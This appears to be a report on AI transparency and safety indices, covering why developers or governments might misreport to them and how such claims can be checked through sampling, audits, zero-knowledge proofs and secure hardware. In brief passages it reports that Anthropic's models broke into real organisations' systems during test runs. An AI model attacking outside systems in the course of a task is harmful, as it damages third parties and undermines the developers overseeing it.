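The FMTI and the AI Safety Index clearly differ in scope. The FMTI has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, including energy use, the pay of data workers and the cost of training. The AI Safety Index has no indicators for these, but it covers military contracts and plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people, which the FMTI leaves out. AI21 Labs could have lowered its FMTI score when it stopped publishing its energy use, but the same decision by OpenAI would probably not have affected its AI Safety Index grade.

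Two indices can reach different findings about the same company's disclosures. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), Wan and colleagues reported that xAI did not disclose risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer would add safeguards or hold back a model. In the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited xAI with a safety framework that contained quantitative thresholds. Both may be right, because the FMTI team gathered its information in May and June 2025, while FLI continued until 8 November. The two indices may also define thresholds differently. The FMTI definition depends partly on what a company would do if a model crossed a threshold, which FLI noted that xAI's framework did not specify.

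Whistleblowing has very different weights in the two indices. A whistleblower policy is worth one point out of 100 in the FMTI. In the AI Safety Index, three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so with equal weights within the domain they would make up 12.5% of the overall score. Different weights may not change the ranking if the same companies do well on most subjects, as is largely the case in the AI Safety Index.

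A rough test is to weight each domain by its number of indicators, so that information sharing counts for 10/37 of the score and existential safety for 4/37. Using the lowest score that each published domain grade allows, Anthropic would get about 2.68, OpenAI 2.19, Google DeepMind 2.10 and Meta 1.06. The order of the top four stays the same. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places, but their published scores are only 0.01 apart and they also swap when the domains have equal weights, so the cause is the rounding of domain scores into letters.

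This fits Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's finding that weights explain little of the disagreement among rating agencies. Their method would be hard to apply in full to the AI Safety Index, though. When one reviewer gives a company a B for governance and another gives it a D, they may have judged the whistleblowing policy differently, or they may have agreed about the policy but disagreed about how much it matters. FLI asks its reviewers for a letter grade and an optional brief justification, which may not be enough to tell a difference in measurement from a difference in weight.

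## Why might a developer or government misreport?

A developer just below a grade boundary can reach the higher grade by improving its safety practices or by describing them too favourably. Its incentive to misreport depends on the gain (G), the probability of being exposed (p) and the loss if exposed (L). If the developer keeps the gain even after exposure, because customers have already signed contracts, a false report is worth G − pL on average. Deterring it therefore requires p to be above G/L.

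Suppose a developer had outside experts test three of its five latest models, and its managers consider telling an index that experts test every model. They expect the better grade to bring in $200,000 of business, but they expect to lose $5 million in contracts and legal costs if someone exposes the lie. Lying is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 4% (200,000 / 5,000,000). At a 2% chance, the company gains $100,000 on average. If random audits raise the chance to 7%, it loses $150,000 on average.

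*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must get approval for their actions, uses a slightly different condition, in which an agent caught by an auditor also loses the gain. The threshold is then G/(G + L), or 3.8% in this example. The paper also counts the effort of preparing an honest or a false report, but its published condition swaps the two. Its starting equations imply that a lie is easier to deter if it takes more work to prepare. An index publisher can use this by asking for supporting documents, which a liar would have to forge.

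### Silence and vagueness

The managers have safer choices than lying. They could leave the question blank or truthfully write, "We work with outside experts to test our models."

| Answer | Gain | Chance of exposure, without and with audits | Loss after exposure | Average result without audits | Average result with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: experts test every model | $200,000 | 2%, 7% | $5 million | +$100,000 | −$150,000 |
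| Vague: we work with outside experts | $120,000 | 1%, 3% | $500,000 | +$115,000 | +$105,000 |
| Blank | $0 | 0%, 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The vague answer has a lower p because someone who learns about the two untested models still can't show that it is false. It has a lower L because the developer can reply that it never claimed to have tested every model. Leaving the answer blank gives others nothing to contradict, but it earns no credit.

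These invented figures show why more checking may not produce fuller answers. With audits, the managers no longer gain from the lie, but they still prefer the vague answer to a complete one that would reveal the untested models. Scorers could change that by giving vague answers no credit. For model documentation, Chae and colleagues suggest requiring a developer's documentation, usage policy and licence to agree, which they argue would make selective disclosure harder to sustain.

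### When is silence bad news?

A well-known argument in economics implies that most developers should disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may understate the number on the label but may not overstate it. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. They should assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

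*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) presents a model in which buyers infer that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

Disclosure can spread from the developers with the best figures to nearly all the others, which economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers had outsiders test 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of their models, and readers know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If nobody discloses, readers assume the average, 50%, for everyone, so the developers at 90% and 70% gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30%, so the developer at 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, so the developer at 30% publishes. The developer at 10% gains nothing by publishing, but readers can infer its figure because it is the only one left.

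Voluntary disclosure works only if disclosing costs almost nothing, readers notice what is missing, and someone can check the claims. The developer or government must also know the truth. Anthropic, for example, did not know at the time that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a paper on markets for AI systems, notes that unravelling, in which sellers disclose because buyers treat silence as a bad sign, is often incomplete in practice. Sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make important features hard to understand. When nutrition labels were voluntary, good products tended to carry them more often than bad ones. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought, so shoppers had evidently not treated a missing label as a sufficient warning.

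### Is disclosure cheap?

Wan and colleagues point out that a developer that reports its model's risks could face more lawsuits from people those risks later harm. Copyright lawsuits, such as the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, also give developers a reason not to disclose their training data. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks unless safe harbours protect them from liability for what they report. Participants wanted these protections and also suggested sharing the most sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies.

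Google gave the FMTI team other reasons for withholding information. It argued that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets to competitors, and that details of training data could help someone poison the data. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such reasons are real or excuses. However, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect model weights from theft. These included Google and Anthropic, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe companies can describe these protections with little or no loss of security.

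IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources that went into its model, and it published a cost of about $10 million. This probably hurt IBM less than a similar disclosure would hurt Google, because the figure was for a small model. The developers believed to use the most computing power were the least open about it.

These drawbacks also make a developer's silence harder to interpret. A seller of apples leaves a box unlabelled only when the label would put buyers off, but Google might withhold its computing figures even if every safety test had gone well.

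### Do readers notice silence?

An index makes a missing answer easier to see by marking it with a zero or an empty cell. Some customers care more about these gaps than others. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged more than twice the FMTI score of those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM, for instance, uses trust as a selling point in its advertising.

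Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, but it scored only 39, so customers can't be the whole explanation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. Both explanations may be right, since a company's customers can influence its priorities.

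### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman recognised that sellers cannot prove everything. For example, a patient can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" has no clear definition. Some survey answers have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its safeguards are fully in operation, based on the company's own survey response. An outsider would need a list of the safeguards and access to Anthropic's internal systems to check this.

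In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, meaning claims that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can check. They found that how much a listener can learn from such claims depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

In a standard version of their model, a developer's safety level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a reader wants to estimate it accurately. If the developer wants the reader to overestimate it by 10 points, it can credibly send at most two messages, "weak" if its level is below 30 and "strong" if it is above. The reader then estimates the level as the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like the reader to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so no developer gains by switching messages. If the developer wants an overestimate of 25 points or more, the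 reader learns nothing from its message.

A developer that wants the highest possible grade regardless of its practices has an even stronger reason to exaggerate. If its answers are cheap talk, meaning it could give them without consequence whether or not they were true, reviewers should therefore give them no weight. FLI's published survey answers don't fully fit that description, because people who know better can contradict them.

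*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a paper about people who rely on AI output, warns that users may confuse cheap talk with verifiable disclosure. Reviewers could make the same mistake when a grading sheet lists a company's survey answer beside a benchmark result that anyone can repeat.

### Which companies take part?

Most companies probably don't expect readers to punish silence, since few now take part in the indices. The number that wrote reports for the FMTI fell from 14 of the 19 contacted in 2024 to 7 of the 23 contacted in 2025. Wan and colleagues give three of the reasons they heard for declining. One company said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, although the three highest scorers are all such companies.

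Companies that refused to report often faced no visible consequence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored six companies that had not written reports but left out the others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Readers are less likely to notice that a company is missing from a table of 13 companies than that it has a low score, such as 14.

The companies that declined to write a report were also not always the least transparent. Anthropic wrote no report but scored 46, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote one. But it did later discuss its provisional scores with the team at length.

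The index's five Frontier Model Forum members scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers want to avoid a very low rank, which brings bad publicity, but have little reason to seek a very high one, because each further disclosure may bring more legal and commercial risk for less benefit. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with five companies that resemble each other in other ways. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

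Participation in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey has held up better. In July 2025, three of seven companies answered: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). That December, five of eight did. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only American company that had not answered, and that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, thought the industry was taking the index more seriously. In FLI's press release, Cumming called the participation a "win for transparency", though FLI has an obvious interest in saying so. In the summer of 2026, Meta answered and xAI stopped, so the total stayed at five, now out of nine.

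Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in that edition, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both changes would be expected if reviewers treated silence as bad news, but there were also other reasons for them. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

FLI also directly rewards companies for answering its survey, which is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. This indicator would count for a sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers weighted all ten equally. Its grading sheet records only whether a company submitted a response, so false answers would get the same entry as true ones.

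### Why do governments care about their rank?

A good rank can bring a government prestige and may reassure investors. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that governments changed their business regulations in response to the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies. In India, several government agencies worked for years to improve the country's position. In 2012 Vladimir Putin set a target of raising Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

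A minister who believes that a better rank attracts investment has a reason to misreport, even though the effect itself is harder to establish. China's complaints about its *Doing Business* rank show that it cared, but not that it submitted false data. AI indices are newer and probably matter less to investors, so the temptation to misreport to them may be weaker.

A ministry can often raise its score without lying, for instance by getting a cybersecurity law passed that nobody enforces. An audit would find nothing false in its answer. Exaggerating is riskier, but the chance of being caught may still be low where outsiders cannot see the evidence, as with the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index.

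The person who gains from a lie may not be the one who suffers when it is discovered, though the simple model also assumes they are the same. A minister who takes credit for a higher rank may have left office by the time anyone finds the error, leaving successors to deal with the embarrassment. Similarly, a company executive may receive a bonus or promotion before the lie is discovered.

### Reasons to answer honestly

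Lying to an index's publisher also carries legal risks. Customers and investors may rely on the same claim and sue if it proves false, and some recent laws penalise false statements about safety. A company's lawyers may therefore object to a lie even if the publisher has no power to punish it. But they may also object to a full answer and recommend saying nothing.

Employees also deter misreporting, especially when many of them know the truth. A false claim about a whistleblowing policy that thousands of staff can read is much riskier than one about a confidential test that five people ran. Even then, exposure can take years, as it did at the World Bank.

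Companies also deal with the same index teams repeatedly. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller had no long-term relationship because this gives the seller the most reason to hide bad news. FLI publishes its index about twice a year, so a company caught misleading it could expect its later answers to be trusted less. Wan and colleagues say that repeated contact with companies increased trust. That may encourage honesty, but a team that depends on companies' cooperation may also hesitate to accuse one of lying.

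Companies sometimes give answers that make them look bad. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, though it could have skipped the question. One candid answer doesn't show that the others are accurate, but it is hard to explain if the company only wanted a better grade.

The stakes are also small. No company loses a licence or pays a fine for getting a C from FLI, and few customers are likely to choose a supplier because it got a C+ instead. This keeps the gain from lying (G) low, but the loss from exposure (L) may be low too. If a false answer gains a company $10,000 and exposure would cost it only $100,000, deterrence requires a detection probability above 10%, compared with 4% in the earlier example. Small stakes therefore discourage lying only if the loss from exposure would still be large, for instance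 because customers or courts rely on the same statement.

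## How can a disclosed safety figure be verified?

A false figure is risky for a company only if someone might check it. Some checks require only a web browser and others require access to the company's documents, staff or computers, but each can settle only some claims.

### Tracing a claim to its source

The easiest check is to find the earliest dated document that contains the claim. AI21 Labs' carbon emissions are a good test case because two papers from the same research group give different figures. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training the company's Jurassic-2 model emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Wan and colleagues later reported the same disclosure as 2 to 300 tonnes.

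Both papers took the figure from the company's own transparency report, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published as *AI21 Labs* (2024). The report gives "2-300 tCO2eq", which the later paper copied exactly and the earlier one interpreted. In a note beside the figure that explains this interpretation, the scorers considered it reasonably precise because only its first digit was unclear and "could be any of 2 or 3". Their reasoning makes sense only if they read the figure as 200 to 300.

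Tracing the figure took minutes and settled what AI21 Labs wrote. It can't settle what the company meant, or whether the figure is right.

This method fails when companies edit or delete their web pages, so index makers need to save dated copies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) saved a copy of the 11 April 2026 model leaderboard, which it used to choose companies for its Summer index. DeepSeek has since released a new model, but readers can still look up the company's position on that date.

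### Checking figures against one another

Arithmetic can help to show what AI21 Labs meant, because the company disclosed several related figures:

| Item | AI21 Labs' disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model size | 60 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the model) |
| Training data | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| Computation | 6 × 10²³ operations |
| Chips | 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPUv4s |
| Duration | 8 weeks |
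| Electricity | 570,000 to 760,000 kWh |
| Emissions | 2 to 300 tonnes |

The amount of computation implies an amount of electricity. Suppose all the work ran on A100s, each with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, and training used 40% of that speed. Suppose also that each chip drew 0.4 kW, and that cooling and other overheads multiplied the total by 1.1 to 1.4. Then:

chip-hours = 6 × 10²³ / (312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 1.34 million

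electricity = 1.34 million × 0.4 kW × (1.1 to 1.4) ≈ 590,000 to 750,000 kWh

This is very close to the company's range, but the match depends on the assumptions. If training had used only 30% of the chips' top speed, the result would be about 780,000 to 1 million kWh. Treating all the work as if it ran on A100s is also a simplification, because the Google chips have a different speed and power draw.

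AI21 Labs may have done much the same calculation. It reported a range, whereas a meter would have given one number, which suggests that the company estimated its electricity use. If it used a similar formula, the match confirms little more than its arithmetic.

Electricity use can then be converted into emissions. Orange's *Keeping watch on the carbon footprint of machine learning* describes a study of 95 models, in which training on mainly coal-fired electricity emitted an average of 512 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and training on mainly hydroelectric power 100.6 grams. At those rates, AI21 Labs' electricity use would have caused between 57 and 389 tonnes of emissions. A figure of 200 to 300 tonnes is well within that range, while 2 tonnes is nearly 30 times lower than the 57 tonnes estimated for hydroelectric power.

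AI21 Labs therefore almost certainly meant 200 to 300. Its report mentions its cloud providers' offset programmes, so the main alternative is that it subtracted carbon offsets to reach the lower figure. An e-mail to the company could settle the question.

A similar check works for the computation figure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 60 billion × 1.2 trillion, or 4.3 × 10²³. The company reported 39% more. Some training methods repeat part of the calculation to save memory, which raises the count to about eight operations per parameter per token and the total to 5.8 × 10²³. The duration is plausible too. The 768 A100s alone would have needed about ten weeks, but the company also had the Google chips.

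These checks show that the figures are consistent with one another, not that AI21 Labs performed 6 × 10²³ operations. They might catch a company that falsified one figure without adjusting the others. But if AI21 Labs had doubled the amounts it reported for data, computation, electricity and emissions, the figures would still be consistent.

Comparing a company's written answers with each other can also reveal inconsistencies. AI21 Labs told Stanford CRFM that "No data augmentation is involved" in its training data, meaning that it had not added synthetic or altered examples. In another answer, it said that outside organisations worked on the "filtering and augmentation phases". Stanford CRFM gave a point for each answer. The second answer may describe the company's usual process rather than this model, but the scorers could have asked the company whether it did.

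All these comparisons assume that the figures cover the same work. AI21 Labs did not say whether its electricity figure covers one training run or also includes experiments and failed attempts. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard, machine-readable label for AI systems that would deal with this problem. Developers would have to report at least the energy used in the released model's final training run, and could list experiments separately. For the energy a model consumes in use, the label would state the task, the hardware and the measurement method. A program could then check every labelled model for consistency, whereas the AI21 Labs check takes someone who knows the hardware an hour or two.

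### Screening many reports at once

With enough reports, statisticians can look for suspicious patterns without examining any one closely. The best-known example concerns the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories report how much of certain chemicals they release each year.

In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the factories' reported figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported falls in emissions did not always match the falls in measured pollution. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures against Benford's law. Under this law, in many sets of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share that begin with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern.

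Factory staff may produce an odd pattern of digits by rounding their figures or estimating them with a crude formula, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone lied. Screening for such patterns takes little effort and helps inspectors decide where to look first, but it can't show which report is false or why.

AI indices have too few numbers for the digit test. If 13 companies each disclosed one electricity figure, the share beginning with 1 could be anywhere from about 5% to 55% by chance. Developers also report most safety results as percentages, which the test doesn't suit. For its Global Cybersecurity Index, ITU has 12,616 answers, 83 from each of 152 governments. The answers are "yes", "partial" or "no", so they have no digits to test, but ITU could look for governments whose "yes" answers rose sharply while they passed few new laws.

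The comparison with air monitors would be more useful for AI because the factories did not control the monitors. A cloud provider's meter could provide a similar check on a developer's reported electricity use.

### Running the test again

Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a published test on it, as Epoch AI did with developers' science scores. This also works for safety tests if the questions and method are public.

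An outsider who tests a model to check a reported figure needs to try enough requests to rule out chance. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and an outsider tries 100 similar requests and gets three harmful answers. Even if the developer is right, three or more would occur about 8% of the time. If the outsider tried 1,000 requests and got 30 harmful answers, chance would be an implausible explanation, because the expected number is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.

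However, outsiders can't check many dangerous-capability results. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading developers run some of these tests on "helpful-only" versions of their models, which don't refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders usually have only the public version, which may refuse a question whether or not it is able to answer it. Developers also keep some test questions secret because publishing them could help an attacker.

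The public version may also change. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a provider has an incentive to serve a cheaper model than the one it advertised. An outsider who gets a lower score a few months after release may therefore be testing a different model. Recording the version and date helps only if the provider labels its versions honestly.

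A multiple-choice test takes little work to repeat, but repeating an experiment on whether a model helps people make a weapon would require recruiting and supervising participants. FLI found that no company had run such an experiment on the models in its Summer index.

Researchers probably seldom cite independent tests of safety claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the share that cite such a test runs from 0% to about 28%.

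### Asking for evidence with each answer

An index maker can ask companies to support each survey answer with a document. Google DeepMind, for example, could send the clause that earned it 10 out of 10 for protecting employees who go to the media. That would show whether the rule exists, but not whether managers follow it. For FLI's questions about ties to outside evaluators, a contract would show the fee and who controls publication, but not whether the developer's investment fund owns shares in the evaluator.

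Some evidence is confidential. AI21 Labs told the Stanford team that its contracts barred it from publishing how it protects its data workers, but that it could share the details with customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. The company received no point because the index counts only public information. An index maker could sign a similar agreement and check the details itself, but readers would then have to trust the index maker, as they do with ITU's confidential files.

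A company can also commit itself to a document without revealing it by publishing the document's hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing one word of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. Suppose Google published the hash of its whistleblowing policy on the day it answered the survey. If the policy later came out in court, anyone could calculate its hash and check whether the document had changed since then.

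Index teams are small and may not have time to check every document. Checking a random sample can still be effective. Suppose 10 of 100 inputs are false and the team checks 20 at random. It misses all ten only if they all fall among the 80 it leaves unchecked:

chance of missing all ten = (80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

The sample therefore includes at least one false input about 90% of the time. The chance is much lower when fewer inputs are false:

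| False inputs among 100 | Chance that 20 random checks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |

The team would need to check about 68 of the 100 inputs to have a 90% chance of including at least one of only two false ones. The table's figures also depend on the team recognising every false input it checks. If it recognises each one only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of ten false inputs falls from 90% to about 66%.

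Sampling may be better at preventing lies than at finding them. With 20 checks, a single false answer has a 20% chance of being checked. If the team recognises half of the false answers it checks, the chance of catching the lie is 10%. That is well above the 4% needed to deter a developer that would gain $200,000 from a lie but lose $5 million if caught. Sampling only deters developers if they don't know in advance which answers the team will check.

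Reviewers could check every answer that could change a company's grade and a random sample of the rest. This would be better than a purely random sample, which would waste effort on answers that hardly affect a score. FLI's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, for a total of 333 entries. Checking a fifth of them at two hours each would take one person a little over three weeks.

### Interviewing staff in confidence

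Documents can't show how a company treats people who raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on documented practices. Confidential interviews could establish whether employees know how to report a problem, whether managers have discouraged them from doing so, and whether outside testers actually had access before a release. At the World Bank, interviews revealed pressure on staff that did not appear in any data file.

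A few interviews can be enough to find a common problem. Suppose managers have discouraged a fifth of a company's 500 safety staff from reporting concerns. Interviews with 15 randomly chosen staff would include at least one of those people about 97% of the time. If managers have discouraged only 2% of the staff, the chance falls to about 26%. Both figures assume that people answer truthfully and that the interviewer, not the company, chooses whom to speak to.

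Interviews are poor evidence for exact figures, because people forget numbers and may never have seen the original results. They also carry risks for staff, because if only five people ran a test, their managers may easily guess who talked. Former employees can be easier to reach, but some have a grievance and others have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

Most of the work is finding people, protecting their identities and getting legal advice, which could take several weeks per company. FLI already has a useful contact in the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report risks. The nonprofit helped with FLI's research on whistleblowing policies.

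### Examining internal records

An inspector with access to a company's records can check claims that outsiders can't. AI21 Labs trained its model on computers owned by Amazon and Google, whose invoices should show how many hours it used each type of chip. Getting those invoices directly from the cloud providers would allow the inspector to verify the computation figure in the full sense, because AI21 Labs doesn't control the providers' billing records. Comparing the company's own disclosures can't test the figure itself.

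An inspector should make two checks on a safety test. First, they can start from the published score, find the original answers, recalculate the score and confirm which version of the model the company tested. They should also start from a full list of test runs, such as the one in the computing logs, and find out what happened to each result. This can reveal tests that the company ran but didn't publish, which an outsider can't discover by re-running the public tests.

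Records can also settle questions of timing. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Its access logs would show how long that period lasted.

There may be too many records for inspectors to read. When Anthropic looked for incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations, it reviewed 141,006 test runs. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person about six years of full-time work. A random sample would probably miss the incidents. Only six of the runs contained any, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Inspectors would need software to flag runs with signs of trouble, such as contact with an outside network, and could then read those runs.

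Inspectors also can't examine records that a company never kept or has deleted. They need weeks of access, technical expertise and permission to see valuable secrets. Few companies allow such access. FLI's reviewers found that almost none gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and they noted that Anthropic had no independent audit and Google DeepMind had no formal one. Readers also have to trust the inspectors, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

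### Proving a test result without revealing the model

With cryptography, outsiders can check some results without sending an inspector into the company. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its secret inputs, which for an AI test are the model's weights.

South and colleagues built a working system for such proofs. It involves five steps:

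1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic rules. A program uses them to produce a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them. The weights stay secret, but the proofs contain their hash, which identifies the exact model.
2. The developer runs the test in the normal way and saves each question and answer.
3. For each answer, the developer makes a proof that the model with that hash produces that answer to that question.
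4. The developer publishes the proofs together, or combines them into a single proof of the total score. Combining them hides the individual answers but takes more computing.
5. A reader uses the small key to check the proofs. If someone has changed an answer or used different weights, the check fails.

Checking is quick, but making the proofs is slow:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
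|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Small sequence model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

For the language model, one output is a single token. Proving 200 one-token answers to a multiple-choice test one after another would take more than six days, and proving a 1,300-token answer the same way would take about six weeks. Developers can make proofs in parallel on different machines, but each machine needs a lot of memory because the key for making this model's proofs takes up 219 gigabytes.

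AI21 Labs' model has 240,000 times as many parameters. As a rough guide, if the time rose in proportion, proving one token would take about 21 years. South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was too slow for the most advanced models.

More specialised methods are much faster. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a calculation by a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. That is still far slower than running the model, and a safety test may require thousands of long answers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists research on proofs of training, which could one day help check claims about how a developer made a model.

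Another difficulty is grading. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, but deciding whether a long answer about a virus is dangerous takes judgment. If a second AI model does the grading, the proof has to cover that model's calculations as well. If people grade the answers, the proof can show which ones they graded, but not that they graded them well.

### Running a test on a chip that signs the result

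Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, where the computer's owner can't read or change the program's data. The processor also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign statements about what ran there.

Suppose a developer and an outside tester agree on a set of 1,000 dangerous requests and a grading program. They record the hashes of the requests, the grading program and the model's weights. The developer loads all three into the protected area, and the processor calculates their hashes before the test starts. When the test ends, the processor signs a record of the hashes and the score. A reader checks the signature with the processor manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the ones recorded earlier. If they match, the reader knows which files produced the score without having seen the weights.

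The test runs at close to normal speed, so the extra cost is mainly for suitable hardware and specialist staff. But readers have to trust the chip manufacturer and the security of its chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection, sometimes by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. This is a particular concern here because the developer has the most to gain from a false result and may keep the computer in its own building. Running the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control would reduce the risk.

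### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a developer publishes a valid proof, or a signed record from a secure chip, that its model refused 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The figure could still mislead readers in several ways:

| Possible problem | Does the proof or signed record rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The developer changed the score from 940 to 970 after the test | Yes |
| A safer model answered some of the requests | Yes |
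| The grading program counted some harmful answers as refusals | No; it shows only that the agreed program ran |
| The requests were much easier to refuse than those real attackers use | No |
| The developer had trained the model on the same requests | No |
| The developer tested ten versions and published only the best result | No |
| Customers use a different version of the model | No, unless the developer also proves which model answers them |

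South and colleagues say that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Proving that the arithmetic is correct doesn't fix a badly chosen test. An independent tester could help by choosing the requests and keeping them secret until the test starts, so that the developer can't train the model on them.

South and colleagues suggest a partial solution to the last problem in the table, in which customers can challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from the model with the published hash. A successful proof covers only that answer, but random challenges can detect a provider that repeatedly uses another model. If a provider secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 50 random challenges would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of those answers. Someone would have to pay for the proofs, and the provider would have to keep the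 records needed to produce them.

Even then, the hash identifies only the weights. Customers use a larger system that may include hidden instructions and separate filters to block dangerous requests. If the developer switched off a filter the day after the test, the hash would stay the same, and every challenge could still succeed.

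## Do index inputs need independent audit?

Index publishers could hire outside auditors to make these checks, or require the rated companies to hire them. But an audit doesn't always make a report more accurate. The best evidence comes from a trial in Gujarat, India, that changed how auditors of polluting factories were assigned and paid.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

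*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, many auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

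The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The ordinary arrangement continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
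- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the ordinary plants, where the auditors did not know this might happen. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

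Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into water. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so other plants had less to fear from a truthful report.

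The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

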